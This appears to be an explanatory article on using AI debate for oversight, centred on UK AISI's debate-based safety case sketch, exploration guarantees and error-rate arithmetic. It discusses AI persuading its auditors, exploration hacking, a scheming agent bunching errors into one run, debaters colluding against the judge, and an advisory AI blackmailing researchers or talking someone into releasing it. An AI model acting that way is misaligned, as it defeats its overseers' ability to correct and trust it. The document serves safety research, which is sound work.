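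The participants were not trying to catch errors, and they heard only one side of political questions that have no agreed answer. The experiments therefore do not measure how often an AI could get a false claim past a careful judge who has help from the AI's opponent. But participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it.

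Strict limits on the length and speed of an AI's statements might help, and debate rules already call for short statements. However, the restricted AI still did as well as the coached debaters, and a future system might persuade people in other ways.

### Allowing for systematic error

Random errors in judgement tend to cancel out over many questions, but systematic errors do not. A UK AISI post on this problem suggests changing the rules of debate to account for errors in unknown places. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may choose up to that fraction of all possible questions and replace the human answers with any he likes.

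If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives these changes. Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 10,000 of them. If Alice's whole case depends on one human judgement, Bob can mark that question and reverse its answer, so she will lose even if her claim is true.

Bob's list of marked questions could be too long to write down, so UK AISI would instead ask a saved copy of Bob about questions one at a time, as in cross-examination. Asking about random questions would show whether he had marked too many. But Bob would have to plan for a huge number of questions in advance, and UK AISI does not know whether a capable but limited AI could do this.

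Another problem is that the 1% limit counts errors across all million questions. Suppose trained debaters use only 5,000 of them. People could be wrong about all 5,000 and still be within the limit. Bob could then reverse every answer the debate uses, so Alice could not prove anything.

Counting errors only among the debaters' own questions would limit Bob to 50 of the 5,000. But the overseer would then need to know that people are right about 99% of the questions debaters choose, and debaters may choose strange ones. UK AISI points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but the error rate on those questions is still an assumption.

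A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. The reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions to get better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second method would give a value for ε, but no evidence that people's real error rate is below it.

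### Training an honest AI

The protocol lists the operations an honest quantum prover must perform, and engineers try to build a machine that performs them. Nobody can write such a list for an honest AI, so developers have to train one. The theorems about debate apply only if training makes both debaters play close to their best strategies.

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher who co-wrote UK AISI's work on debate distinguishes what the theory of debate aims to guarantee from what training achieves. The theory aims to ensure that the outcome is honest whenever both debaters play nearly as well as possible. Someone still has to show that training gets both debaters to play that well.

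Failed training matters more in a debate than in a proof with a single prover. If a single prover has not learned to produce proofs, the verifier rejects its answers, so the protocol becomes less useful but stays sound. In a debate, a badly trained opponent can fail to expose a false claim, which the verifier may then accept. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of proof work.

Training can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Suppose Bob could win by pointing out a certain flaw, but does so in only one debate in a million. In 100,000 training debates, he has about a 10% chance of pointing it out even once and being rewarded. His results might level off, and the developers could mistake that plateau for the best possible play.

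UK AISI wants "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards. It lists several ideas for getting such evidence:

- Train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much better the debaters could do.
- Train another model to predict the gains from trying new strategies.
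- Study the debaters' internal structure for signs that they stopped improving because they had failed to explore.

UK AISI says that it does not yet know how to get reliable guarantees and expects to need new methods for examining models' internals.

### When a single error is too many

A customer who rejects a quantum computer's answer usually loses only the time needed to run the program again. The customer can also repeat a sound protocol until the chance of accepting a false answer is as small as the task requires. But an AI agent's action may be impossible to undo, so discovering later that it was a mistake may not help.

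Even a very low error rate can produce many errors over enough decisions. An AI that makes one error per million decisions will average ten errors over ten million. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is only about one in 22,000. Keeping the chance of any error below 1% over the same ten million decisions would require an error rate of about one in a billion.

Ten errors may be acceptable if each is a faulty line in a draft that someone will correct, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a little damage. For example, if the worst decision costs £100 and developers retrain the AI after every 1,000 decisions, it can do at most £100,000 of damage before the next update. If one decision could kill thousands of people, retraining afterwards would be too late.

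### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. It covers only a low-stakes setting and an AI that is not extremely superhuman.

One copy of the AI advises the company's researchers but cannot run code. Another works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent might spend 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, then send out a research paper. The company puts the paper through several debates, uses it only if it passes all of them, and resets the data centre. The company also keeps training both copies through debate while it uses them.

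The safety case for the agent depends on four claims, in which ε is now the AI's own error rate.

| Claim | What mathematics could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | Debaters with realistic computing power can play these strategies | Training finds the strategies, and neither debater holds back |
| Debaters that play this way give wrong answers at most a fraction ε of the time | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a judge who considers every possible argument | Considering every argument leads to the truth, and people make few systematic errors |
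| The error rate stays at or below ε during use | Continued training limits the total damage in a low-stakes setting | Developers update the AI often enough and update every copy |
| An AI with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Enough errors to cause the outcome are unlikely in one run | Experts have judged correctly how many errors it would take, and the data centre is secure |

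A soundness theorem mainly supports the second claim, and only part of it. The theorem compares debate with a process too long to carry out, in which a judge considers every argument and counterargument. If people make the same mistake throughout that process, an accurate debate will reproduce the mistake. Some true statements may also depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.

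UK AISI expects to use a model that imitates human judges, because training requires far more verdicts than people can give. The developer would therefore need evidence that people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately. A judge model that deliberately misrepresented people's views could undermine the whole case.

For the fourth claim, UK AISI considers how many bad actions it would take for the agent to sabotage a research project. It assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, because nobody knows where the human judgements fail. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and an agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 takes 10,000 actions per run. The agent will make an average of ten errors per run, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%.

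A scheming agent's errors would not be independent. It could behave perfectly in 99 out of 100 runs and make 1,000 errors in the other, for an average of only 10 per run. This example is an inference. An overseer would need a limit on errors within each run, and an average over many runs does not provide one. UK AISI does recognise the related danger that an agent might coordinate across separate runs despite the resets, because the same model does the work each time.

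The advisory copy needs its own safety case, because it could persuade or blackmail researchers into giving it more freedom. One reason UK AISI gave for considering the setting low-stakes is that the copy can influence the world only through persuasion. After the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, this reason is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail. A few errors could be disastrous, and training on them afterwards would not undo the damage. UK AISI suggests holding debates about possible actions before the AI takes any of them, but it is far from confident that this would be enough.

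UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. AISI's research agenda treats theoretical guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internals. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and it leaves open how far such honesty leads an AI to act well when it does research.

### Critics and replies

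Readers of UK AISI's post questioned whether exploration guarantees make the problem any easier. Suppose an AI knows a long random password that people could check but would never guess. Training can't reward the AI for revealing the password until it has done so at least once. One reader argued that ensuring an AI would reveal everything it knows that people can check is almost as hard as aligning it. The sketch is more hopeful, on the grounds that missed reward is easier to define than scheming.

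The same reader doubted that developers could tell when training had gone far enough, because debaters might keep improving as long as training continued. It is also unclear whether even a perfect debate would lead to the truth on the questions that matter.

Another reader expected the AI systems to talk someone into releasing them, or to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. In reply, a defender of the sketch agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part, called it a stopgap, and was unsure that debaters would become honest. But the defender argued that honesty has a better chance when a debate narrows to a single point, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims.

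The debaters might also cooperate against the judge. The reply was that a debater who hides an opponent's error gives up a reward, so a good exploration guarantee would be evidence against cooperation. A judge model could join them, but it might be too weak to, since it needs only human-level ability in a narrow field. Both replies depend on evidence that developers do not yet have.

One reader worried that questions unlike any people have considered before would confuse judges, and that philosophical reasoning is too slow and fragile to correct the judges' errors in time. A respondent suggested writing formal theories for parts of such a subject, so that the system would depend less on human answers. The reader answered that several formal theories of philosophical problems had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. The respondent compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which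 is wrong in extreme conditions but reliable within tested limits.

The reader objected that nobody can state exactly where these theories are right, and that building them into an AI could be disastrous, especially if the AI faced adversaries. According to the reply, debaters could argue that a question falls outside a theory's tested limits, and the system would then decline to answer it, though this would limit what people could use the AI for. The plan could therefore fail if a competitor gained a decisive advantage by using an AI that did answer such questions.
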